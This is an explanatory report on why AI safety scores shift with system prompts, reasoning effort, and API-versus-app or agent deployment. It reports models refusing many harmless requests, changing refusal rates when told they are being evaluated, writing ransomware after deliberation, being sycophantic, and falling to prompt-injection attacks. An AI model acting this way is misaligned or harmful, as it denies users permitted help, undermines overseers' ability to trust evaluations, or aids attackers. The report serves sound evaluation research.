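Anthropic's table fits this pattern reasonably well. Counting every harmless answer to a harmful request as a refusal, which is only roughly right, gives Opus 5 a *d′* of 4.9 without the claude.ai prompt and 4.8 with it, while its criterion falls from about 0.7 to 0.2. On the same rough calculation, Sonnet 5 has the lowest *d′* of the four models on claude.ai, even though it gives the fewest harmful answers there. It gives so few largely because it refuses more readily, and it refuses about three times as many harmless requests as the others.

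### Can a prompt do the work of training?

A small student experiment compared safety instructions in a prompt with safety training. It used two 8-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1, one with extra safety training and one without. The student wrote three prompts: a few sentences about being helpful and harmless, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of detailed rules. Each model answered the same kinds of questions with every combination of these prompts and with no prompt.

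With suitable prompts, the model without the extra training came within 5% of the safety-trained model's refusal rate on toxic requests. It also refused fewer harmless requests, about half as many on a difficult set and a fifth to a tenth as many on an easier set. However, the safety-trained model was a weak baseline on the difficult set, where it refused 98% to 100% of the harmless requests.

The experiment can't establish that prompting is better than training, because the two models were built on different base models (one from Alibaba's Qwen family, the other from Meta's Llama), each condition was run only three times, and the scores varied a lot between runs. The results do make it plausible that a prompt can move a weakly trained model to a refusal score close to that of a heavily trained one. A tester who sees only the scores would have trouble telling which developer had trained its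 model heavily.

The difference matters after the test, because an operator who deletes the prompt loses the protection.

### Changing a product by editing its prompt

Anthropic used the claude.ai system prompt to address problems in how Opus 5 handled conversations about self-harm. Before releasing the model, it found that Opus 5 sometimes suggested substitute methods to people who were harming themselves, gave long, roundabout answers, and speculated about diagnoses. It added instructions against these behaviours, including one against suggesting physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes, as a way of coping. Anthropic reports that the new prompt "meaningfully reduced" the problems, but gives no separate figure for the edit's effect.

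Anthropic changed the system prompt just before launch, so the public never used Opus 5 with the earlier prompt on claude.ai. Because the fix was in the prompt, anyone who uses Opus 5 through the API without similar instructions may still get the original behaviour. Anthropic encourages API developers to add comparable safeguards. It had also updated the prompt for Fable 5, which largely dealt with problems in self-harm conversations and child safety, according to that model's system card.

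System prompts also change in products already in use. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, tracks the published prompts and notes that Anthropic updated Opus 4's prompt twice without giving the model a new version number. A test of "Opus 4 on claude.ai" could therefore go out of date with no visible sign.

Willison also compared the system prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has rules against giving specific protocols for dosing illegal drugs and against drawing copyrighted characters. The second rule includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison typed in the same request, Fable 5.1 declined to draw Sonic and produced a skateboarding axolotl. Because the model and the prompt both changed, it would usually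 be hard to tell which caused a new refusal. In this case it was almost certainly the prompt, since the model offered the same substitute as the prompt's example.

### Telling the model that it is being tested

A forum post, *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, tested the effect of adding a note to the system prompt. The note said that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. The first experiment covered eight models and 16,000 runs. On harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, the note lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate by about 34 percentage points and raised that of qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, by 22 points.

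The result for Claude is odd because people usually worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched. Mentioning safety researchers may have made the harmful requests look like legitimate research, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

The opposite directions of these changes matter more to a comparison than their sizes. Suppose both models refuse 60% of harmful requests without the note. If the note lowered both rates by 34 points, each model would refuse 26%. Both scores would be far below the models' normal refusal rates, but a reader would still correctly conclude that the models were equally cautious. With the reported effects, Claude would refuse 26% and qwen3 82%. Adding the same sentence to both prompts would have created a 56-point gap between two equally cautious models.

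The real effect is probably much smaller than 22 points. The follow-up, which reports 32,170 runs, used prompts from a collection by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In one sample, the note lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.0 points and raised qwen3's by 5.7. In a larger sample, with 297 prompts per condition, it lowered Opus 4.7's rate by 6.7 points and raised qwen3's by 5.4. The note had no clear effect on four other models. The author had also attributed the 22-point effect to qwen3 noticing the test in its written reasoning, but that finding did not replicate on a fresh sample.

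Based on the later figures, the note would widen the gap between the two models by about 12 points instead of 56. A 12-point change is still enough to reverse many rankings.

Nobody has peer-reviewed the post either, and LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with the help of language models. However, the author fixed the plans for the follow-up experiments in advance and released the code and data. The two models moved in opposite directions, and each moved in the same direction in all three samples. The post also cites work by Burnat and Davidson that found similar differences between models. The directions of these changes are more reliable than the headline figures of 34 and 22.

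Removing the note may not solve the problem, because test questions may carry their own cues. The follow-up also compared prompts that people had labelled as evaluations with prompts they had labelled as ordinary use, and the six models refused the evaluation prompts 7.5 to 13 points more often. The follow-up interprets this as a sign of such cues, but acknowledges that length and formatting could explain it. A simpler explanation is that safety tests contain more requests that a model ought to refuse.

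### No prompt, the default prompt or the same prompt

Testing without a system prompt gives every model the same starting point and lets anyone repeat the test, but almost nobody uses a product that way. Such tests also favour developers who train safe behaviour into the model over those who put some of their safety work in the system prompt. Without its system prompt, Fable 5 would score 58% on conversations about self-harm that its consumer version handles appropriately 96% of the time.

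The lower figure, from tests with an empty system prompt, is arguably the relevant one for many API products. A company that builds an invoice assistant probably won't mention suicide in its system prompt, but a distressed customer might still bring it up.

Testing each model with its developer's default prompt comes closer to what consumers encounter. This suits a comparison between two products, because the prompts are part of what the customer is choosing and should affect the score. But different prompts are a confound when the aim is to find out which company trained its model better.

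Testers also often can't get the real prompt. Anthropic is unusually open, but it publishes only one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats have other versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool missing from the published prompt, the model's reply described further blocks of instructions that depend on which features are on. A model's account of its own prompt isn't always reliable, but this one fits what Anthropic says. A tester who pastes the published text into the API is therefore testing an approximation of claude.ai.

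The remaining option is to give every model the same prompt, but this doesn't ensure that it has the same effect on each. The student experiment also tested its three prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the difficult harmless questions, the list of principles produced the fewest refusals from GPT-4o and Claude, while the detailed rules produced the fewest from Gemini. With differences like these, the choice of wording can unintentionally favour one developer.

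*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how often models refuse biology research questions, uses one neutral system prompt for its main results and repeats part of the test with four alternatives. One alternative has no system prompt, one gives the model a professional role, one presents the user as legitimate, and one tells the model to refuse when in doubt. The researchers chose all four before running them, so they couldn't pick wordings to suit their conclusions.

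This checking matters more when the gap between models is small. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of the harmless questions and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.4%, a gap too large for any of the prompt effects described above to reverse. But the models in Anthropic's table are only about one percentage point apart without a prompt, and changing the prompt changed their ranking.

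## Does more reasoning make a model safer or less safe?

More reasoning tends to make a model better at ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document, if the model has clear rules to follow. When users make harmful requests, more reasoning makes some models refuse more often and others less often. Changing only the reasoning setting can therefore raise or lower a safety score.

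### Switches, levels and budgets

Some models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off. Others have named effort levels, such as low, medium and high in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Some have both. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi reports that this model has an extended thinking mode and an effort setting, which defaults to high but can be changed to medium or low. Researchers who run open models on their own machines can also control the length of the reasoning directly by setting a token budget.

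"High" is the top reasoning level on gpt-oss, but the technology site allthings.how reports that it is the third of five on Claude Opus 4.7, below "xhigh" and "max". The site also reports that Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code, its coding tool, to xhigh when that model launched.

Effort levels such as "low" and "max" aren't tied to a common measure of reasoning. A level is usually a request for more or less reasoning, and at the same level a model might write 200 tokens of reasoning on one prompt and 20,000 on another. Counting tokens only partly solves this problem, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and some models make better use of the same number of tokens. A higher level also may not improve the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Opus 4.7 scored 43.0% at low effort, 55.4% at xhigh and 54.7% at max.

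Some products choose the reasoning setting automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, depending partly on how complex the request was and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". In a safety test run through such a product, different prompts could go to different models, and rewording a question could change which model answered it.

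### How reasoning could help or hurt

Suppose someone words the exploit request from the first section to look like routine maintenance. A model that answers immediately may not recognize that the request is for an exploit. A model that reasons first can work out what the user would end up with, recall its rule on exploits and check the result against that rule.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) say that several conditions must hold for extra reasoning to make a model safer. There must be clear rules, and the model must know them, distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read, and apply the rules correctly to cases unlike those in its training. The researchers claim only that extra reasoning helps with applying the rules, since it can't fix a rule that is vague or missing.

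Reasoning can also lead a model towards a harmful answer. In an example from *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), Qwen3-235B Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, considered the dangers of a request for ransomware, then wrote the code anyway as "educational" material. DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, refused the same request.

A model's reasoning may contain harmful information even when its final answer is a refusal, which matters if the user can read the reasoning. When a model does comply, good reasoning may make its help more useful to a criminal. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an early assessment of R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, found that R1's reasoning was more of a safety concern than its final answers, and that models with stronger reasoning could do more harm when they answered unsafe questions. An attack success rate doesn't measure how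 useful the harmful answers are.

### Pairs of models with and without reasoning

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compares five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. In each of three runs, every model received 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Language-model judges labelled each answer a refusal or compliance. The main score, calibration, is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.

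| Reasoning / non-reasoning model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Calibration | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
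| Qwen3-235B Thinking / Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

The reasoning model was clearly better in one pair and clearly worse in two. The manuscript treats the Gemini gap as inconclusive because it is slightly smaller than the study could reliably detect.

OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful prompts and GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90%, so a test with only harmful prompts would rank o4-mini as safer. But o4-mini also refused about half of the harmless prompts. It was more cautious and also worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, scoring about 1.8 on the *d′* measure from the previous section, compared with about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 open models, found reasoning models generally safer, according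 to the matched-pair manuscript. The choice of measure may explain the difference, because that study used attack success rates, which don't penalise over-refusal.

The Qwen3 pair gives the cleanest comparison of the five because both models come from the same base model. Of 600 shared prompts, only the Instruct version was right on 103, and only the Thinking version was right on 37. In 79% of those 103 cases, the Thinking version had explicitly weighed whether to comply. The two may well have had different training after the shared base, because the manuscript lists them as two models, although it also describes them as one model with a thinking toggle.

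The manuscript also sorts 2,844 pieces of reasoning by how the model approached the decision. When the model treated the decision as a real dilemma, it handled 81% of harmful prompts and 81% of harmless prompts correctly. When it assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious, the figures were 61% and 97%. The manuscript calls the second pattern a red flag. Another reading is that deliberation is associated with more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. On this evidence, weighing a request at length doesn't make a model better at telling the two apart, since *d′*, which measures that ability, is about 1.8 for the dilemmas and 2.2 for the decisions treated as obvious.

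These gaps may matter little in everyday use. In a smaller test whose harmless prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, the reasoning model matched or beat the non-reasoning model in all five pairs, and o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both got a perfect score of 1. But the test used only 25 prompts of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The results of *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* also need some caution because the manuscript is anonymous and there is no sign that it has passed peer review. Its public listing still describes it as under review at COLM 2026, a conference on language models.

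### Why these pairs don't isolate reasoning

When a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model from the same company differ in safety, the cause could be their size, age or safety training rather than reasoning. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, while the model it is compared with has 72 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a later generation than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, an early assessment of R1 and o3-mini, found o3-mini much safer and suggested that R1 needed more safety work. Both models reason, so the use of reasoning can't explain the gap.

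DeepSeek's smaller R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned to imitate R1's written reasoning but didn't go through the same reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In one comparison in the matched-pair manuscript, it wrote longer reasoning than R1 but refused only 65% of harmful prompts, against 85% for R1. Both refused 8% of harmless prompts. The manuscript concludes that R1's advantage depends on reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but R1 is also about 20 times larger, which could explain some or all of the difference.

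A better test is to turn reasoning off in a single model. The manuscript attempts this by telling seven reasoning models to answer without working through the problem first, but only two did so. Gemini 2.5 Flash's calibration barely changed, while o4-mini's fell from 0.45 to 0.22. If the o4-mini result is right, reasoning helps that model a lot. But o4-mini does much worse than its non-reasoning partner, so comparing those two models would wrongly suggest that reasoning hurts calibration.

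However, four of the five models that ignored the instruction and kept reasoning also lost between 0.17 and 0.31. The system prompts in the previous section changed refusal rates, and this instruction may have lowered scores in a similar way, so it's unclear how much of o4-mini's loss came from the missing reasoning.

### One model, with reasoning on and off

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) avoided that problem by switching reasoning on and off in four open models. The researchers used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, chosen to be difficult, and generated 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. Four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and the researchers recorded whether the model refused each prompt more often than not.

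Reasoning left this verdict unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more often with both types, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse both more often. Like most of the system prompts described earlier, reasoning mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

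One explanation is that these models have largely settled on an answer before they write any reasoning. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first reasoning token. It predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would eventually refuse, where guessing would give 50%. They also cut the reasoning off partway and generated several answers from the same point. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the answers nearly always agreed.

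Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the reasoning text does influence refusals. When they held one piece of reasoning fixed, the model's decision varied much less from one answer to the next. These results are compatible if the opening lines of the reasoning largely determine whether the model refuses. A model could lean towards refusing on one attempt at a prompt and towards answering on another, and then rarely switch.

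The decision to refuse can change later in poorly trained models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal of refusal while models reasoned about harmful requests. In models with poor safety scores, the signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning, and these models refused more often when their reasoning was cut short. Phi and Qwen3 models showed little or no drop, which fits Ri and colleagues' results for the same families.

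Asking a non-reasoning model to reason isn't a reliable way to make it comparable with a model that has a built-in reasoning mode. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the cue "Let's think step by step" on four model families and found small, mixed changes in refusals.

The system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results for large commercial models with reasoning on and off, though not for separate effort levels. Anthropic tested prompt injection in coding tasks, giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It repeated the test with probes that check incoming text for hidden instructions.

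| Model | Reasoning | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% |

Reasoning more than halved the successful attacks on Opus 4.8 but made no clear difference to Opus 5, which already resisted nearly every attack without it. About 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning, compared with about 33 without it. This is weak evidence of harm, because chance could produce a gap of that size even if every attempt were independent. Attempts at the same scenario probably aren't independent, which weakens the evidence further.

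Elsewhere in the same system card, a table compares models under different reasoning settings. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer-use tasks and Mythos 5 refused 85.71%. The Opus figure averages runs with and without reasoning, while the Mythos figure comes only from runs with reasoning. Some of the eight-point gap could therefore come from the difference in reasoning settings.

### Does more computation make attacks harder?

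In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues argued that giving a model more time to reason could make it more robust to attacks. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks they used. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

The clearest gains came on tasks where it was easy to tell whether an attack had worked. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page into which the researchers had inserted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. On some arithmetic tasks, though, attacks became more successful as reasoning increased before becoming less successful, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

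For harmful requests, more reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but made little difference against an automated attacker that adapted to the model's answers. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to the scoring, because the attacker often ended up with a question that OpenAI's policies allowed the model to answer, and the judge still counted the answer as harmful. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't show that reasoning helps with harmful requests from such an attacker.

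They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five compute levels, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Requested compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
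| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable. The second row probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because the prompts tested on the lowest level had broken higher levels, while those tested on the highest level had broken only lower ones.

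Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated parts of this work on 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they ended its reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. This method controls reasoning length better than a named effort level does, but it can force a model to stop or continue at an unnatural point.

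QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions at the largest reasoning budget, up from 35% at the smallest. It protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. In both tests, the prompt explicitly told the model what to ignore or protect. More reasoning had little effect on refusals of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. The two research groups therefore agree more than the later paper's title suggests.

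Zaremba and colleagues disagree with Wu and colleagues mainly about what counts as a failure. Zaremba's group judged the final answers, which makes sense if users never see the reasoning. Wu's group also judged the reasoning by itself, because open models and some commercial APIs reveal it. On that measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness against prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the reasoning models.

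Their explanation is that each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful, just as each repeated attack is another chance to succeed. If the chance were one in 10,000 per token, the chance of revealing something harmful at least once would be about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000, though the real risk won't be the same for every token.

How much harm a model's reasoning can do depends on the attacker's aim. A secret key is compromised as soon as it appears in reasoning that the attacker can read, but a hidden instruction to send an email does no damage if the model considers it without acting on it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution because some agents use tools while they reason and could take a harmful action before giving a final answer.

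Other work suggests that models don't benefit equally from extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning adds most to models that are already robust, because it can help a model apply its rules to an attack only if the model saw something similar in training. The Opus results don't fit this well, since the weaker model gained more. However, Opus 5 had very little room to improve. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort against attacks aimed at its reasoning and found that higher effort gave no extra protection.

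### When the sign is known

More reasoning usually makes a model safer against prompt injection when the model has a clear rule about which instructions to ignore. OpenAI's researchers and an outside group both found this, and the large improvement in Opus 4.8 supports it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more reasoning made models less safe when the attacker could read the reasoning and the test counted what it revealed. For harmful requests with hidden reasoning, whether more reasoning helps or hurts depends on the model, and a model that refuses more often may also refuse more harmless requests.

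Much less is known about the effort levels that customers can select on current commercial models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) varies each model's effort setting on the same 285 prompts. It measures an ethical choice rather than refusals, specifically how often a model puts protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences. More effort made several models do this less often, but no pattern held for every model. These experiments don't show whether more effort makes an agent less likely to exceed its permissions or deceive its user during an ordinary task.

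The effect of reasoning settings, like that of system prompts, depends on the model. In Ri and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on made GPT-OSS-20B look safer on harmful requests and Qwen3-8B look less safe.

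## Do results from the developer API hold for consumer products and agents?

Results from the developer API do not reliably hold for consumer products or agents. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the matching chat app. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps, and some rankings reversed.

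Most testers use the API anyway, because a program can send thousands of requests through it. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 app queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, a test of 1,000 questions takes 20 hours, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated queries to its app.

### What changes with the surface

The API is the closest most outsiders get to the model alone. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audits chatbots for online harms, calls it the vendor's "thinnest deployment" but notes that it can have its own filters. Other ways of accessing the model add more. A coding agent lets the model read and edit files and run commands over many steps. A third-party host runs another developer's model on its own servers, or forwards requests to others that do.

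| What can differ | API call | Chat app | Coding agent | Third-party host | What an evaluator can record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The tester's own | The developer's, mostly hidden | The tool's own, plus any in the project's files | The tester's, perhaps reformatted | Everything the tester wrote, seldom the rest |
| Filters | Some | Often more | Depends on the product | The host's, the developer's, both or neither | Blocks, but not their cause |
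| Memory | Only what the tester sends | Saved facts and past chats | Project files and earlier steps | Usually as on the API | Whether it was on, and often its contents |
| Tools | Only those the tester adds | Search and others, sometimes automatic | Files, commands, often the web | Only those the tester adds | Tool calls, where the product shows them |
| Routing | Usually one named model | May switch between models | May give subtasks to other models | May switch between servers | The model name the service reports |
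| Updates | Fewer under a dated model name | At any time | Also with each new software version | Also when the host changes its software | The date, the version and repeat runs |

A tester can remove some of these differences. Wang and colleagues turned off memory and most tools, opened a fresh browser for every question, and sent each question to the API and the app within seconds. They could not see which weights the app was using, or whether the company was quietly sending some accounts to a different version. A reported model name doesn't show either, since it's only a label the company applies.

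Results can differ even between two interfaces to the same developer API. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a LessWrong post, describes custom-trained models that answered differently through OpenAI's newer interface than through its older one. The two interfaces may mark up the user's text differently, and the models may have learned to associate certain behaviour with the old markings, but this is the post's guess and only OpenAI could confirm it. Models without custom training may not show the same effect.

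### The same prompts in both places

Few researchers have compared the API and the app on safety. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes the comparison as largely untested for health questions. Most AI testing uses the API, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier evaluations of suicide-related questions focused on the apps, so their results may not hold for products that other companies build on the API.

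The most detailed safety comparison concerns users sliding into delusion. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and pseudo-science. They sent each one to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and chatgpt.com. The language model Kimi K2 then played the user for 20 turns in each of the 56 conversations. Research assistants scored every reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. The researchers chose API versions that OpenAI's documentation describes as meant for outside evaluation of the chat app's models, so the match should have been about as close as an outsider can get.

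GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API. GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times GPT-5's in the app, but the ratio works out at about six or more through the API. An API test would have correctly shown that GPT-5 was safer, but it would have made the improvement look about twice as large as it was for ChatGPT's users.

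With only 14 conversations per condition, the exact ratios are uncertain. The two human graders agreed only moderately, and they knew when they were grading the app because they had pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. The main results stayed the same when GPT-5 was the judge.

*Dual Standards* (2026) looked at content moderation, which is closer to misuse. The researchers put 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the apps and the APIs. With GPT-4o as the judge, both apps moderated 18% of their responses. The Circumvention Corpus, a website that summarises such research, gives the API figures as 9% for Gemini and 13% for GPT-5. GPT-5's difference of five in 100 could easily be chance. The gaps were much bigger with other judges, and with Claude as the judge, the ChatGPT app moderated 15.6 times as often as the API. The apps were stricter with every judge,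 but the size of the gap varied too much for the study to provide a correction factor.

One of Wang and colleagues' nine benchmarks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but none tested misuse. The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version that reverses who was at fault. A model is being sycophantic if it sides with the writer in both versions, and its score is the share of pairs where it doesn't.

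| System | Not sycophantic, API | Not sycophantic, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 70.6% |

GPT 5.3 Instant ranks last of the seven models through the API but third in the apps. Haiku 4.5 beats it by 5 points through the API but loses to it by 26 in the app. Wang and colleagues advise against using their data to compare companies, because the subscriptions differed, and each score rests on only 100 pairs. But Haiku's 28-point drop is far too large to be noise. The order also reversed between two OpenAI products on the same subscription. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API and lost to it by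 3.1 in the app.

The apps were stricter about sensitive statements but mostly more sycophantic, and the two GPT models in the delusion study changed in opposite directions. Studies of other behaviour, which are only indirect evidence about safety, are just as mixed. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), models scored their support for a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores meaning stronger support. Grok 4.1 Fast consistently gave 75 through the API but gave 0 in 13 of 15 runs on the web. Other models in the study were more credulous on the web than through the API. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to psychological questionnaires through the API than through the apps, although the researchers had expected the apps to have stronger restrictions. Testers therefore can't estimate an app's score by adjusting the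 API score by a fixed amount.

### Can a tester make the API behave like the app?

Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions caused the gap by copying the apps' system prompts, which have circulated publicly, into API calls for five systems. The prompts made the API's answers about as variable from run to run as the app's, but the accuracy gap shrank by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Varying the sampling settings had no clear effect on accuracy either, and varying the reasoning budget mattered in only one of the cases tested.

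The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The apps may also run slightly different weights, in which case part of the "surface" gap is a difference between models. The companies could settle this, but they seldom do. The Decoder, reporting on a study of ChatGPT's news sources, noted that OpenAI doesn't explain why its web and API results differ.

Updates make API and app results harder to compare. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Grok's web version averaged 71 after an unannounced patch, then fell close to zero within three months, by which time it was running a newer model. If an API score dates from March and an app score from May, the gap between them may therefore reflect changes over those two months as much as differences between the API and the app. Wang and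 colleagues avoid this by sending both requests within seconds of each other, but their results can still go out of date.

### When another company hosts the model

There is much less evidence on third-party hosts, and most of it comes from problems in studies of other questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) accessed Google's Gemini 3 Pro through two Google services and through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models. The scoring program couldn't find a usable answer in 3.0% of the multiple-choice responses from OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% from each Google service. The OpenRouter calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so some responses probably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

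Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, which reversed one result. One of the agent set-ups lowered Gemini's multiple-choice safety score by 1.6 points when those answers were included, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. In another part of the study, Gringras had to discard 2,000 records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A tester who hadn't checked which model was responding would have published them as Gemini 3 Pro's results.

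### From a single call to an agent

Gringras's main question was what happens to a model's safety score when a scaffold splits its work into several steps. The version revised in October 2026 covers 60,112 scored answers from six models. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

- **Direct API:** one call, with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons, may use a simple tool, and continues for up to five rounds.
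- **Multi-agent critic:** a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for safety and accuracy, and the first may then revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** one call splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines them.

The questions came from four benchmarks, covering social bias, sycophancy, common misconceptions and the refusal of harmful and harmless requests.

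| Model | Safe answers, direct API | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
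| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds changed it by no more than 2 points, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Of the five models that answered all four benchmarks, Llama 4 ranked last through the direct API and second under map-reduce.

The effect of map-reduce differed most between models on the sycophancy questions. It lowered Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrank from 38 points to about 2. The average over the five models tested barely changed, so these effects don't show up in it.

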